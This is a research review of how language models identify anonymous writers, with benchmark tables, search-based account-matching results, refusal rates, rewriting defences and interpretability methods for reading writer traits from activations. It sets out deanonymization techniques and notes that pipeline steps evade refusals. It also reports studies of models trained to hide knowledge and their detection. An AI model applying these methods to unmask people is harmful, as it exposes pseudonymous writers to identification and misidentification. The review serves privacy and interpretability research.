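Desai and colleagues replaced these anecdotes with a large test. They gave each model one text at a time, with no web access or other tools, no list of candidates and no writing samples. They removed bylines and similar direct clues, but mostly left in citations of the writer's own work. The table shows what percentage of the time each model named the right person. For papers, any co-author counted.

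| Texts | Number | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private reviews for a 2020 machine learning conference (ICML) | 15,136 | 55.4 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 | 5.4 |
| Private reviews by six volunteers | 398 | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Public peer reviews | 1,559 | 21.4 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 5.7 |
| Computational linguistics papers | 120 | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.7 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
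| Stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32.0 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 22.8 | 2.4 |
| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |

The ICML result is the most impressive. The reviews came from 3,342 people, so even a random guess from the full list would be right only about 0.03% of the time. Because the reviews were private, the models could not have memorised the answers. The 55.4% figure allows for small differences in names, such as a missing middle name. Requiring an exact match lowers it to 50.1%.

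The second row is weaker evidence about reviewers in general, because Opus 5.5 named the writer of 66% of the ordinary reviews by the two most senior volunteers but 23% of those by the other four.

The public texts give slightly cleaner evidence for Opus 5.5 than for Fable 5.2. They all appeared after Opus was released, but Fable was released in November, about ten days after Desai and colleagues finished collecting them. Fable probably wasn't trained on them, since its stated knowledge cutoff is June 2026. But the researchers' own standard is the release date, and by that standard only the private reviews are sure to have been absent from Fable's training data.

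### Reddit users

Reddit users usually write under invented names, so for these comments the models had to give the username. The table shows accuracy by how much the user had written in the same subreddit (a Reddit community) over a year.

| Posts and comments in the subreddit | Comments tested | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 12.8% | 7.2% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33.1% | 18.4% |
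| 201–500 | 223 | 53.6% | 29.0% |
| Over 500 | 165 | 68.9% | 36.0% |

Working out the subreddit from the topic and naming its most prolific member, which wouldn't require recognising anybody's style, can't explain most of the result. The comments came from only 32 subreddits, but Fable correctly named about 225 people at least once (26% of the 860 users), so it must have been telling apart about seven people per subreddit on average.

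The overall 31% is not an estimate for Reddit as a whole, because every comment had at least 200 words and most of the subreddits are about science, programming or other specialist subjects. Fable named the writers of 79% of the comments in a subreddit for C++ programmers, but only 13% in one for questions about anthropology. Active users also contributed more comments to the test, and Fable's accuracy falls to 24% when every user counts equally.

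### How much of this is style?

The most obvious clue to a writer's identity is a citation of their own work. Only 7% of the public reviews contained one, but these reviews account for about a quarter of Fable's correct answers on the public set. Desai and colleagues did not check the ICML reviews for self-citations because doing so would have required a change to their ethics approval. If ICML reviewers cited themselves equally often, Fable must still have named the writers of more than half of the ICML reviews without self-citations.

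Topic could also explain how a model identifies an author. In the test on 34 new papers, Opus 5.5's accuracy rose from 12% with keywords to 53% with the abstract and 76% with the full text. The gain from abstract to full text is only about eight papers, too few to say much about style in any case.

Peer reviews make a better test, because a paper's topic doesn't determine who reviews it. Among public reviews that a detector had not labelled as AI-generated, Opus named the reviewer 2.0% of the time from the reviewed paper's title and abstract, and 28.4% of the time from the review itself. So nearly all the clues are in what the reviewer wrote. But a review contains the reviewer's opinions, technical preferences and favourite references as well as their style, and this comparison doesn't separate them.

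Paraphrasing comes closer to separating style from content. Rewriting texts to hide the writer's style lowered accuracy far more on the volunteers' private reviews than on papers. Style probably matters a great deal for private reviews and much less for papers, though a rewrite can also blur small details of content. Nobody has run the more direct test in the TruesightBench proposal, which is to have many people write on the same assigned topics.

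### What the models' explanations can show

The models also had to explain their answers. When Fable named Joyce Carol Oates as the writer of a new story in *The New Yorker*, with 93% confidence, it cited her subject matter and sentences with no grammatical subject. That explanation may not describe how it recognised her. SFist reports that Piper often found the explanations for her own texts wrong, and suspected that the models made them up afterwards to justify a name they already had.

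Desai and colleagues checked whether the claims in such explanations were true. Four models had explained their answers for 2,000 ICML reviews, and one of them, Gemini 4 Argon, then used web search to check the explanations' factual claims about the outside world. It found support for 95.9% of the 5,414 claims it could assess. This check was not independent, since Argon was one of the four models, and most statements in the explanations can't be looked up at all. A model that judged the same text several times mostly cited the same evidence each time.

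Neither result shows that the model based its answer on the evidence. A model that had recognised Oates in some other way could still describe her style accurately, and probably in much the same way each time.

The explanations do help predict whether an answer is right. Fable was correct more often when it mentioned technical reasoning or references to earlier work, and less often when it mentioned the general structure of a review (a correlation of −0.36). This might mean that a review's content helps identify its writer, or that Fable mentions structure when it has recognised nothing. To find out whether a cited feature matters, a researcher would have to change only that feature and see whether the answer changes.

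### Familiarity predicts who is at risk

The models' developers don't publish their training data, so Desai and colleagues could not look up how much of each person's writing the models had seen. Instead, they gave each model only a name or username, asked it to rate how well it knew the person from 0 to 3, and averaged two ratings. This self-reported familiarity was a good predictor of whether the model would name the right writer. The table counts a writer as known if the average was at least 1.5, and gives the percentage of texts for which each model named the right person.

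| Texts | Opus 5.5, not known | Opus 5.5, known | Argon, not known | Argon, known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.7 | 56.3 | 0.0 | 54.3 |
| Papers (best-known author) | 17.6 | 37.6 | 14.3 | 35.4 |
| Public reviews | 2.5 | 29.4 | 4.4 | 38.6 |
| Reddit comments | 4.2 | 43.6 | 6.0 | 65.9 |

On Reddit, Opus's ratings separated the accounts it could identify from those it couldn't with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the user's activity over the past year. One model's ratings also predict another's accuracy, perhaps because both trained on much of the same public writing. Familiarity carries another risk because a model can often imitate the users it recognises.

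However, a model can still identify a writer to whom it gives a low familiarity rating. Argon rated most of the Reddit users as barely familiar, and 70 of its 126 correct answers were for people in that group. Claude likewise named Stevens after answering that it did not know him. A model may have learned how someone writes without associating much with their username. Familiarity also doesn't show whether models rely on style or content, because a model trained on a lot of someone's writing will have learned both.

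### Reasoning effort and length

Desai and colleagues varied the setting that controls how long Fable reasons before it answers, using 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts. For accounts that Fable rated very familiar, accuracy barely changed, from 88% at the lowest setting to 89% at the highest. For those it rated a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8% to 38%. (The paper also gives this rise as 8.4% to 44.2%, probably counting only comments that Fable answered at both settings.) For unfamiliar accounts, accuracy was zero at every setting except the highest, where it was 8%.

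The researchers compare this to factual questions, where reasoning helps models more with rare facts than with common ones. If the comparison holds, a quick answer understates how much information a model holds about lesser-known writers. But the "little familiar" group had only 19 accounts, and this part of the study ran through Claude Code, where Fable refuses much more often. The figures could have changed if it refused different comments at different settings.

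Piper's and McArdle's experience with fiction fits the finding that Fable does better on longer stories. Part of that advantage may come from who writes long stories. Nobody has cut the same stories to different lengths and compared the results.

Fame had a much larger effect than length. Fable named the author of all 34 stories by writers whose books had at least 10,000 ratings on the website Goodreads. For writers with no Goodreads profile, it named the author of 4% of the stories.

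### What a confident answer is worth

An accuracy of 27%, which is what Fable achieved over all the public texts together, may not sound like much of a threat. But the models also stated how confident they were, and Fable's confidence is informative. A quarter of its answers came with a confidence of 25% or more, and 86.6% of those were right. For 1,000 texts, this works out as follows:

| Fable's stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
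|---|---|---|---|
| 25% or more | 250 | 217 | 33 |
| Under 25% | 750 | 53 | 697 |
| All | 1,000 | 270 | 730 |

Discarding every answer with a stated confidence below 25% would remove a fifth of the correct names and nearly all of the wrong ones. About 3 of the 1,000 answers would be wrong despite a stated confidence of 80% or more. DeepSeek's stated confidence, by contrast, is almost useless. The model gave a confidence of 25% or more for 72% of its answers, and only 7% of those were right.

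The 87% depends on whose texts the model is given. Suppose Fable could name the writers of only 27 of the 1,000 texts instead of 270, because most of the writers had published little. If it still gave confident wrong answers at the same rate for the rest, about 22 of its confident answers would be right and 44 wrong, an accuracy of only a third. The real figure would probably be higher, since models tend to be less confident about unfamiliar writers. Still, confident answers about the general public would need a separate test before anyone relied on them, because wrongly naming an innocent person can do as much harm as correctly unmasking a writer.

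Overall accuracy changes little when the question is repeated. In five runs on the same Reddit comments, Fable's accuracy stayed between 29.9% and 31.1%. It was right every time for 25% of the comments and wrong every time for 63%.

### Matching whole accounts with search

A person with little public writing has some protection against a model that works from memory alone, but less against a system that can search. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, gave language models everything a pseudonymous account had posted, along with either web access or a large set of profiles to compare it with. The models mainly used what people said about their work, interests and lives, with style playing a minor part.

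Fable's confident answers correctly identify 22% of the people who have a match (recall), and 87% of those answers are right (precision).

| Task | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Find the real identity behind 338 accounts on the forum Hacker News, with web search | 67% | 90% |
| Match 987 LinkedIn profiles to 89,000 Hacker News accounts | 45% | 99% |
| Match 5,000 Reddit users' earlier comments to 10,000 sets of later ones | About 33% | 99% |
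| Match 9,781 Reddit users across film communities by the films they discussed | 2.8% | 99% |

The web search cost between $1 and $4 per person. In the task in the last row, recall at 90% precision rose with the amount of shared detail, from 3% for people who had mentioned one film in both places to 48% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

These figures are probably too high for people who try to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues needed to know the right answers, so they used accounts whose owners had openly linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and removed the links and other direct identifiers before the test. People who post such links are probably less careful about what else they reveal. The Reddit tasks avoid this problem by splitting one account in two, but someone who runs two separate accounts may behave differently on each.

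Most real accounts also have no match in the set that an attacker searches. If $\pi$ is the share of accounts that do have one, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+\pi w+(1-\pi)f}$$

Here $r$ is the recall, $w$ is the share of accounts with a match for which the system picks the wrong person, and $f$ is the share of accounts without a match for which it names somebody. When $\pi$ is small, even a tiny $f$ makes the precision low.

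Lermen and colleagues estimate that recall would still be 9% at 90% precision if only one account in 10,000 had a match, but their experiment was too small to support this. Among a million accounts, 100 would have a match, and the system would correctly identify 9 of them. For 90% precision, it could make only one false match in the whole million. The test had only about 5,000 accounts without a match, so the estimate must rest on having seen no false matches among them. That result is compatible with a false-match rate as high as about 0.06%, which would mean 600 false matches in a million accounts and a precision below 2%.

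### SALA, an agent that measures style

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, put more weight on style. Their method, SALA, measures features such as sentence length, punctuation and the share of distinct words in two news articles. It gives these measurements to GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, which judges whether the same person wrote both articles.

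When the agent had to find candidates with web search, the true author was among its 20 candidates for only 1.2% of the articles, and the agent never picked the right one. With a prepared database of journalists and their past articles, the true author was on the list for 78% of the articles. The agent then ranked that person first for 7.8% of the articles and in the top three for 15.6%.

SALA did better at judging whether one particular journalist had written an article. Its F1 was 0.67 with 10 past articles to compare and 0.83 with 500. Half of the test articles were by that journalist, so always answering "yes" would also score 0.67 on the usual definition of F1. Style counts therefore added little until there were many samples of the journalist's work, as we would expect from the Federalist study, where the evidence came from word rates over thousands of words.

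Newspaper journalists may still be identifiable despite the 7.8% result. Fable 5.2 is a much stronger model than GPT-4.1 and may be able to recognize a journalist's style without a database, but no study has run both models on the same articles.

### Refusals

The simplest protection for anonymous writers would be for models to decline to name them, but models rarely do. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused most often, but on fewer than 2% of the texts. They named nobody for 6% to 7% of the texts, counting both refusals and answers that the author was anonymous.

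Refusal rates depend heavily on the product used to access the model. Given the same 1,258 Reddit comments, Fable gave no answer for 14 through the API and 323 through Claude Code. In a follow-up on 500 comments, it correctly named between 22 and 181 users, depending on the product and the wording of the request.

The reasons it gave for refusing are also a weak basis for protection. Most refusals cited the harm of naming the wrong person, and far fewer mentioned privacy. As models become more accurate, the first reason applies less often, but correctly identifying an anonymous writer does just as much harm.

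Even consistent refusals would not stop every attempt to identify a writer. Zhang and Zhang found that GPT-4.1 usually refused only when openly asked to unmask somebody. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic for a similar reason, because each step in their system, such as summarising or ranking, looks like ordinary use. They suggest that AI companies monitor for misuse and that websites limit bulk access to users' posts, but they tested neither measure.

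### Rewriting the text

Authorship obfuscation means rewriting a text so that its style no longer identifies the writer. Desai and colleagues had Argon do this twice for each text. The table shows, as percentages, how often Opus 5.5 and Argon itself named the writer before and after the rewriting.

| Texts | Opus 5.5, original | Opus 5.5, rewritten | Argon, original | Argon, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
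| Private reviews | 41.2 | 15.6 | 40.7 | 14.9 |
| Public reviews | 20.8 | 14.8 | 23.5 | 15.2 |
| Reddit comments | 16.8 | 10.4 | 10.0 | 6.9 |
| Stories | 20.1 | 16.3 | 18.6 | 15.8 |
| Papers | 34.7 | 31.4 | 31.7 | 25.0 |

Rewriting removed more than 60% of the correct answers on private reviews and about a third on Reddit and public reviews. The drops for stories, and for papers with Opus, are too small to rely on, since Opus's accuracy on one sample of unchanged texts varied by four points from run to run. Rewriting protected well-known writers the least. Of 34 stories by writers Opus rated very familiar, it attributed 32 correctly before rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards.

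Zhang and Zhang tried to improve on plain paraphrasing with guided rewriting. The agent first identifies the features that revealed the author, such as a favourite technical term or sentence pattern, and the rewrite then targets them.

| Defence | F1 for one journalist | Author in top three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.827 | 15.6% |
| Plain paraphrase | 0.762 | 3.5% |
| Guided rewriting | 0.561 | 1.2% |

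Guided rewriting clearly worked better against this agent. However, the same agent both advised on the rewriting and tried to identify the author, so the rewrites removed the clues it was known to use. A different model might use other clues. A fair test would use one model to guide the rewriting and a stronger one, such as Fable 5.2, to guess the author.

The writer is much harder to identify from text labelled as AI-generated. Fable named the reviewer for 45% of the public reviews that a detector labelled human, 24% of those labelled mixed and 3.5% of those labelled AI. This difference is larger than the one paraphrasing made, perhaps because the AI supplied many of the opinions as well as the wording. But reviewers who rely on AI may also be less well known, so the gap doesn't measure how much AI writing protects a particular person.

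### Deleting old posts

Deleting a post doesn't change what a trained model has already learned from it. Desai and colleagues point out that writers therefore can't withdraw from existing models. Deletion could still help against systems like the one by Lermen and colleagues, which need the posts themselves. It might also keep posts out of future training data if nobody has kept a copy. No study has measured either effect.

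Refusals leave the model's knowledge in place too, because they only withhold the answer. Someone with access to the model's activations might still find information about the writer there.

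## What activations could reveal about a writer

Access to a model's activations would put writers at extra risk only if the activations revealed something that neither the model's answers nor a simpler analysis of the same text would reveal. The comparison with simpler analysis matters because the model computes its activations from the text, and anyone who has the text can analyse it directly.

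Sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders, unlike probes, don't require a researcher to choose properties in advance, so in principle they could reveal facts about a writer that nobody had thought to look for.

### Sparse autoencoders

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used a sparse autoencoder to extract a large number of interpretable features from a transformer with a single layer. Researchers have since applied the method to much larger models. As in GLASS, an encoder turns the activations $h$ into a long list of features $f$, and a decoder turns these back into approximate activations $\hat h$. Training adjusts both to minimise

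$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert f\rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the features' sizes multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, which penalizes having many features active at once.

For example, suppose the activations are (3, 4) and the decoder has three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two features can reproduce the activations exactly with sizes 3 and 4, and the third can do so alone with size 5. The penalty is 7λ for the pair and 5λ for the third feature, so training favours the third feature. Some autoencoders drop the penalty and instead keep only the largest $K$ features for each token.

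The features come without names, so researchers usually show a language model some passages in which a feature is active and ask for a short description. They then check whether a model can predict from the description how active the feature will be in other passages. A good score doesn't prove that the network learned anything useful, because features from a network with random weights can score about as well. Training a second autoencoder on a randomised copy of the network is therefore a sensible control.

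### A detector that names its clues

In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) set out to build a detector of AI text whose decisions a teacher or editor could inspect. They ran documents through Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and converted its activations at four layers into sparse autoencoder features. They kept each feature's highest value in each document. They then trained a logistic regression to learn which features indicated AI text, using 610,000 English documents written by people and by 41 language models.

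The table gives the AUC of this detector and two others. "Clear features" are those whose descriptions predicted their activity with a correlation of at least 0.7. The stylometric classifier uses more than 930 measures, such as punctuation, function words and parts of speech.

| Detector | Texts like those in training | Separate test set | RAID benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stylometric classifier | 0.819 | 0.777 | 0.775 |
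| Gemma 2 2B, retrained as a detector | 0.998 | 0.856 | 0.936 |
| Autoencoder features, all | 0.971 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| Autoencoder features, clear ones only | 0.952 | 0.882 | 0.930 |

The features came from an ordinary language model with no training in detection, yet they did much better than stylometry on new kinds of text. This is some of the best evidence that activations contain more information about a text's origin than the usual stylometric measures do. But the stylometric classifier did not count ordinary vocabulary, and the study did not include a plain word-frequency baseline, the kind that did so well in Laubrock's experiments. Some of the strongest features also responded to the type of document, such as web page code or software licences, so part of the advantage may not come from style.

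On academic peer reviews, every trained detector was nearly perfect, including the stylometric one. Dugan and colleagues suspected that something about this dataset made the task too easy, and used the features to find out what. These are some of the most influential ones, with the number of reviews in which each was active:

| Feature | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Double colons after a bold heading | 11 | 54,293 |
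| The word "thorough" | 9,606 | 79,708 |
| "I" at the start of a sentence or after punctuation | 78,205 | 10,209 |
| "Seem" or "seems" used to give an opinion | 59,993 | 1,133 |
| A closing bracket followed by a full stop or similar mark | 45,779 | 30 |

A short program could count nearly all of these clues, but the autoencoder found them among thousands of possible ones without anybody having to guess them first. It might do the same for one person's habits if a researcher compared that person's texts with other people's on the same topics.

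To test whether the descriptions were accurate, Dugan and colleagues had a language model rewrite documents to remove one described feature at a time. Removing the features that the detector weighted most heavily tended to change its score most, with a correlation of 0.69 to 0.81 on peer reviews and 0.36 to 0.62 on the more varied documents. The researchers also gave the model the full list of features that had marked a document as AI-generated. After three rounds of rewriting, the detector's verdict changed on 60% to 100% of the AI documents, compared with at most 8.7% after a simple request to make the text sound more human. As with the guided rewriting by Zhang and Zhang, the same system produced both the advice and the verdict, so another detector's verdict might not have changed.

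The descriptions can still mislead an auditor. In an informal check, about half of the features matched their descriptions almost perfectly, and the rest were narrower than described. For instance, a feature described as responding to the name "Tom" might respond only when "Tom" follows "Hello".

### Features in a model trained on novels

*Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues, 2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 public-domain books, then looked for features involved in writing fiction. The sparse autoencoder had 82,944 features, of which up to 64 could be active for any token. A language model proposed 1,632 labels for recurring patterns in 3,600 texts generated by the trained model. The researchers searched for features that matched the labels, then tested whether removing a feature made a fitting next word, such as "danger",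 less likely relative to an alternative, such as "comfort".

Six groups of features survived. The support score is the average drop in the fitting word's advantage when the researchers removed the feature.

| What the feature seems to do | Support score | Tests in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|
| Frame a conflict with high stakes | 0.847 | 79% of 24 |
| Introduce an immediate threat | 0.527 | 83% of 24 |
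| Set up the discovery of a hidden truth | 0.142 | 62% of 32 |
| Make survival costly at the end of a story | 0.138 | 61% of 64 |
| Set up an uncanny or secret investigation | 0.018 | 44% of 32 |
| Explain how a story develops | 0.016 | 53% of 216 |

The first two are reasonably convincing, but the last two did no better than chance. All six concern plot or a general mode of prose, not a particular author's style. The method could hardly have found an author's style, because it searched only texts the model wrote. A fairer search for author identity would run the autoencoder on the original novels and look for features that stay active across one author's books but not across other books in the genre.

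### Turning activations into text

A sparse autoencoder leaves the researcher with thousands of features to interpret. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the list of features with ordinary sentences. Their method, developed at Anthropic, uses two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser $V$ receives the activations $h$ for one token and writes an explanation $z$. The reconstructor $R$ sees only the explanation and tries to recover the activations. Training reduces the average error:

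$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-R(z)\rVert_2^2,\qquad z\sim V(h)$$

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert_2^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation vector. An FVE of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The two models are first trained on summaries of texts written by Claude, which brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. Further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. At least a fifth of the variation is still missing, and a writer's identity may affect the activations only slightly, so it could easily be in the missing part.

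The explanations mention traits of users, such as gender or occupation, when the conversation gives clues to them. One example involves a user's native language. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and the explanations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not change the language of the answer. In five such conversations, each with a different language, the explanations repeatedly mentioned the language the model later switched to and hardly mentioned others.

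The model seemed to have inferred that the user was not really an English speaker, from cues that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call spurious. They traced the behaviour to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. The explanations therefore revealed an unfounded inference about the user, which could have misled an investigator who took it as fact.

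Natural language autoencoders also produce explanations with made-up details. For a text about Korean historical records, an explanation might name a specific chronicle that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more often true than claims about specific details, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred in the explanations for neighbouring tokens. A writer's name is a very specific claim, so it would deserve less trust than a broader description such as "an academic who writes about labour markets".

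Even a correct name may not have come from the activations. The verbaliser is a language model with its own knowledge of famous writers, and it could guess a name from a vague impression of the topic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it might infer things that the activations don't contain. They also expect a model given the full text to do well on all the tests they used to measure the explanations, so those tests don't show that activations reveal more than the text does.

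### A dashboard of inferred user traits

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built a chatbot that displayed what it had inferred about its user. They trained linear probes on Llama 2 Chat 13B to predict a user's age group, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Real conversations with these labels were hard to find, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 role-play the users.

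The researchers made two kinds of probe. For the reading probes, they added a sentence beginning "I think the age of this user is" (or the gender, or another trait) and used the activations at its last token. For the control probes, they used the activations at the end of the user's last message, with no such sentence added. GPT-4 judged that adding a control probe's direction to the activations changed the model's answers in the expected way on 93% to 100% of the 30 test questions for each trait. For example, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but it said there were no direct flights after the researchers shifted its activations toward low socioeconomic status.

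Accuracy generally rose in later layers, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that the probes were not simply picking up information from the raw text. Garg (2026) tested this in *How High Is 0.6?* by training a classifier on the words and letter sequences in the same conversations, without using a language model.

| Trait | Groups | Reading probe | Control probe | Words and letters only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
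| Age | 4 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 2 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Education | 3 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Socioeconomic status | 3 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The simple classifier beat the control probe on every trait, so anyone with the conversations could have inferred the traits just as well without the activations. Some of the classifier's accuracy came from quirks of the role-playing models, since it fell when Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama's (to 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status). The probes may depend on the same quirks.

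Garg calls the simple classifier's score the floor, and the highest possible score the ceiling. The useful number is the share of the gap between them that a probe recovers:

$$U=\frac{\text{probe}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

This share is large for some properties. In other work, probes trained to separate true from false comparisons of numbers were 97% accurate on statements about Spanish translations, while a classifier trained on the wording of the same comparisons scored 49%. With a ceiling of 1, $U$ is 0.48/0.51, or about 0.94. Judging a translation takes knowledge of Spanish, which the model learned in training but which can't be read from word counts. Recognising a well-known writer also takes knowledge from training, so the poor result for user traits doesn't settle whether activations would help to identify writers.

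Later studies of user traits had mixed results. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), users stated a trait at the start of a conversation, and probes checked whether the model still represented it later. Accuracy stayed above 90% for Llama but fell to 67% for age in OLMo. Retaining a trait the user has stated is easier than inferring it from how they write. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) asked Kimi K2.6, a large reasoning model, to assign users to demographic groups from their conversations. It did better than always choosing the most common group only for gender and English proficiency. Its accuracy for gender was 58.6%, compared with 49.8% for that baseline. The near-perfect scores on role-played users are therefore a poor guide to what a model can infer about people in general.

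### Gwern's proposal

In *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs* (2025), Gwern argues that a model's answers give only a lower bound on the information it has about a writer, since a wrong answer may only mean that the prompt failed to elicit it. Labelled examples don't solve this problem, because no dataset covers everything a model might infer.

Gwern proposes to measure a model's information about an author by its effect on prediction. A researcher would run a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations for several texts by one author about different topics, and keep the features that stay constant. These features would represent whatever the model has inferred about the author. The researcher would then hold them fixed while the model processes a text by somebody else, and measure how much worse its predictions become. The more the model normally relies on information about the author, the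 more its predictions should worsen.

The result can be expressed in bits per character. For a text of $n$ characters by author $Y$, the cost of assuming author $X$ is

$$c=\frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{p(\text{text}\mid\text{features of }Y)}{p(\text{text}\mid\text{features of }X)}$$

The fraction is a likelihood ratio, like the ones Mosteller and Wallace computed for Hamilton and Madison. As an illustration of what a result might look like, Gwern suggests about 0.01 bits per character. That sounds negligible, but over 1,000 characters (fewer than 200 words) it adds up to

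$$0.01\times 1{,}000=10\text{ bits},\qquad 2^{10}=1{,}024$$

The text would then be about 1,000 times as probable under the right author as under the wrong one. If the same ratio held against each of 1,000 other candidates, and all the candidates were equally likely beforehand, the right author would have about a 50% chance. With a million other candidates, the chance would be about 0.1%.

The 0.01 figure is plausible, though it is not a measurement. The largest gain from further training a model on one author was about a fifth of a bit per token. At four characters per token, that is roughly 0.05 bits per character, though not all of that gain was personal style. Ten bits would also not be much more than models already reveal in their answers. Picking one reviewer out of the 3,342 in the machine learning study takes 11.7 bits, and Fable 5.2 named the right one for more than half of the reviews.

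No published test of the proposal seems to exist. Gwern's own directory of work on truesight lists the proposal but no experiment testing it. The closest experiment is in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (Stropkay, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch for each of eight novelists, using about 643,000 tokens per author, and measured how well each model predicted a book held back from training. In ten repetitions with different books and samples, the author's own model always predicted the book best, so every attribution was correct.

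Stropkay and colleagues then hid parts of the texts and trained new models. Models trained on only function words picked up reliable differences for five of the eight authors, those trained on only content words for six, and those trained on only the sequence of parts of speech for three. But each was a separate model trained on hundreds of thousands of words by a known author, so the experiment doesn't show what a single general model has already inferred from a short text, which is Gwern's question.

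Anyone who tries the proposal will have to deal with a few complications:

- Features that stay constant across one author's texts may do so for everybody, such as a feature for English prose, or may reflect the author's favourite subjects. Comparing authors who wrote on the same prompts would help with both.
- Forcing any features into a model can make its predictions worse. The researcher should therefore force in the right author's features as well, as the formula assumes, instead of comparing the wrong author with an undisturbed model.
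- A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction errors could cost more than 0.01 bits per character by themselves. Leaving the original activations in place, and adding only the difference between two authors' features, would avoid most of this damage.
- The cost depends on which wrong author the researcher picks. Swapping a teenager for a retired judge measures mostly age and profession, while swapping two judges comes closer to measuring individual style.

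The method would improve on a probe in one way, by counting only information that affects the model's predictions. It would still give only a lower bound on what the model has inferred, because the chosen features may miss some of it.

### Would access to activations add to the risk?

Activations might reveal more about a writer than a model's answers do, because models can represent information that their answers leave out. Probes clearly outperformed answers when small models had to recognise AI text. Fable 5.2 also named many more of the Reddit users it had only a little information about when it had longer to reason, so its quick answers understated the information it had.

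Refusals could make this gap much wider if the model still has the information it withholds. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. Reading the models' internals helped to recover the fact, but methods using only inputs and outputs worked better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a similar result for a model trained to hide why it behaved oddly. AI agents investigating it could find the reason using a natural language autoencoder, even without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

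Activations arguably add little risk, because an attacker would usually have an easier way to identify a writer. Training a probe for a particular writer requires texts known to be theirs. With those texts, the attacker could also use word counts or an authorship embedding, without needing a language model's activations. Zhang and Zhang's agent, for example, computes most of its measurements with standard text-analysis software and gets the rest by asking a language model about the text.

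When asked who wrote a text, the strongest models refuse on fewer than 2% of texts, so refusals currently hide few of their guesses. It is also mainly the companies developing these models that can read their activations. Outsiders can read the activations of models whose weights are public, but the ones in these studies are far weaker than the models that are good at naming writers.

The point about labelled texts has two exceptions. The first is that a probe for a trait such as profession or native language can be trained on other people's texts and then applied to a stranger's. This could narrow the list of candidates even for someone who has never published anything, though not by much. The four traits on the dashboard make 4 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 72 combinations, so even perfect predictions would only reduce a million candidates to about 14,000 if the combinations were equally common. Garg showed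 that a model trained on word counts from labelled texts can also predict such traits. The second exception is the natural language autoencoder, which needs no labels. It tends to invent details, so any names it gives are unreliable, but it could suggest a candidate for somebody to check.

For outsiders, then, activations probably add little to the risk today. That could change if developers train their models to reliably refuse to name writers. The answers would then reveal less, but the activations might reveal as much as before. Access to the activations would become more valuable to a company's own staff, a government that could compel the company to cooperate, or someone who stole the model. The same would apply to public models once they become good enough at naming writers, because anyone can read their activations.

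### An experiment that would decide

Existing studies don't settle the question because none compares activations with both the model's best answers and a good analysis of the text. A decisive experiment could use volunteers who agree to be identified, half with a lot of public writing under their own names and half with almost none. Each would write several new, private texts on the same set of prompts, so their choice of topic could not identify them.

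The researchers would first find out how much somebody can learn without the activations. They would give the model plenty of time to reason, ask each question several times, and have it assign a probability to every volunteer as well as name a writer freely. They would also train a classifier on word counts and an authorship embedding, using known texts by the volunteers. Combining all of this gives a probability for each candidate. Adding the activations gives a second probability, and the average gain in bits is

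$$G=\text{average of }\log_2\frac{p(\text{writer}\mid\text{answers, text analysis, activations})}{p(\text{writer}\mid\text{answers, text analysis})}$$

If the activations raise the correct writer's probability from 10% to 40%, the gain for that text is 2 bits. If they add no new information, $G$ should be zero or slightly negative, because a classifier with thousands of extra inputs can overfit. The researchers should fit everything on some prompts and measure $G$ on others. They should also group the texts by volunteer when calculating the margin of error for $G$, since ten texts by one person are not independent tests.

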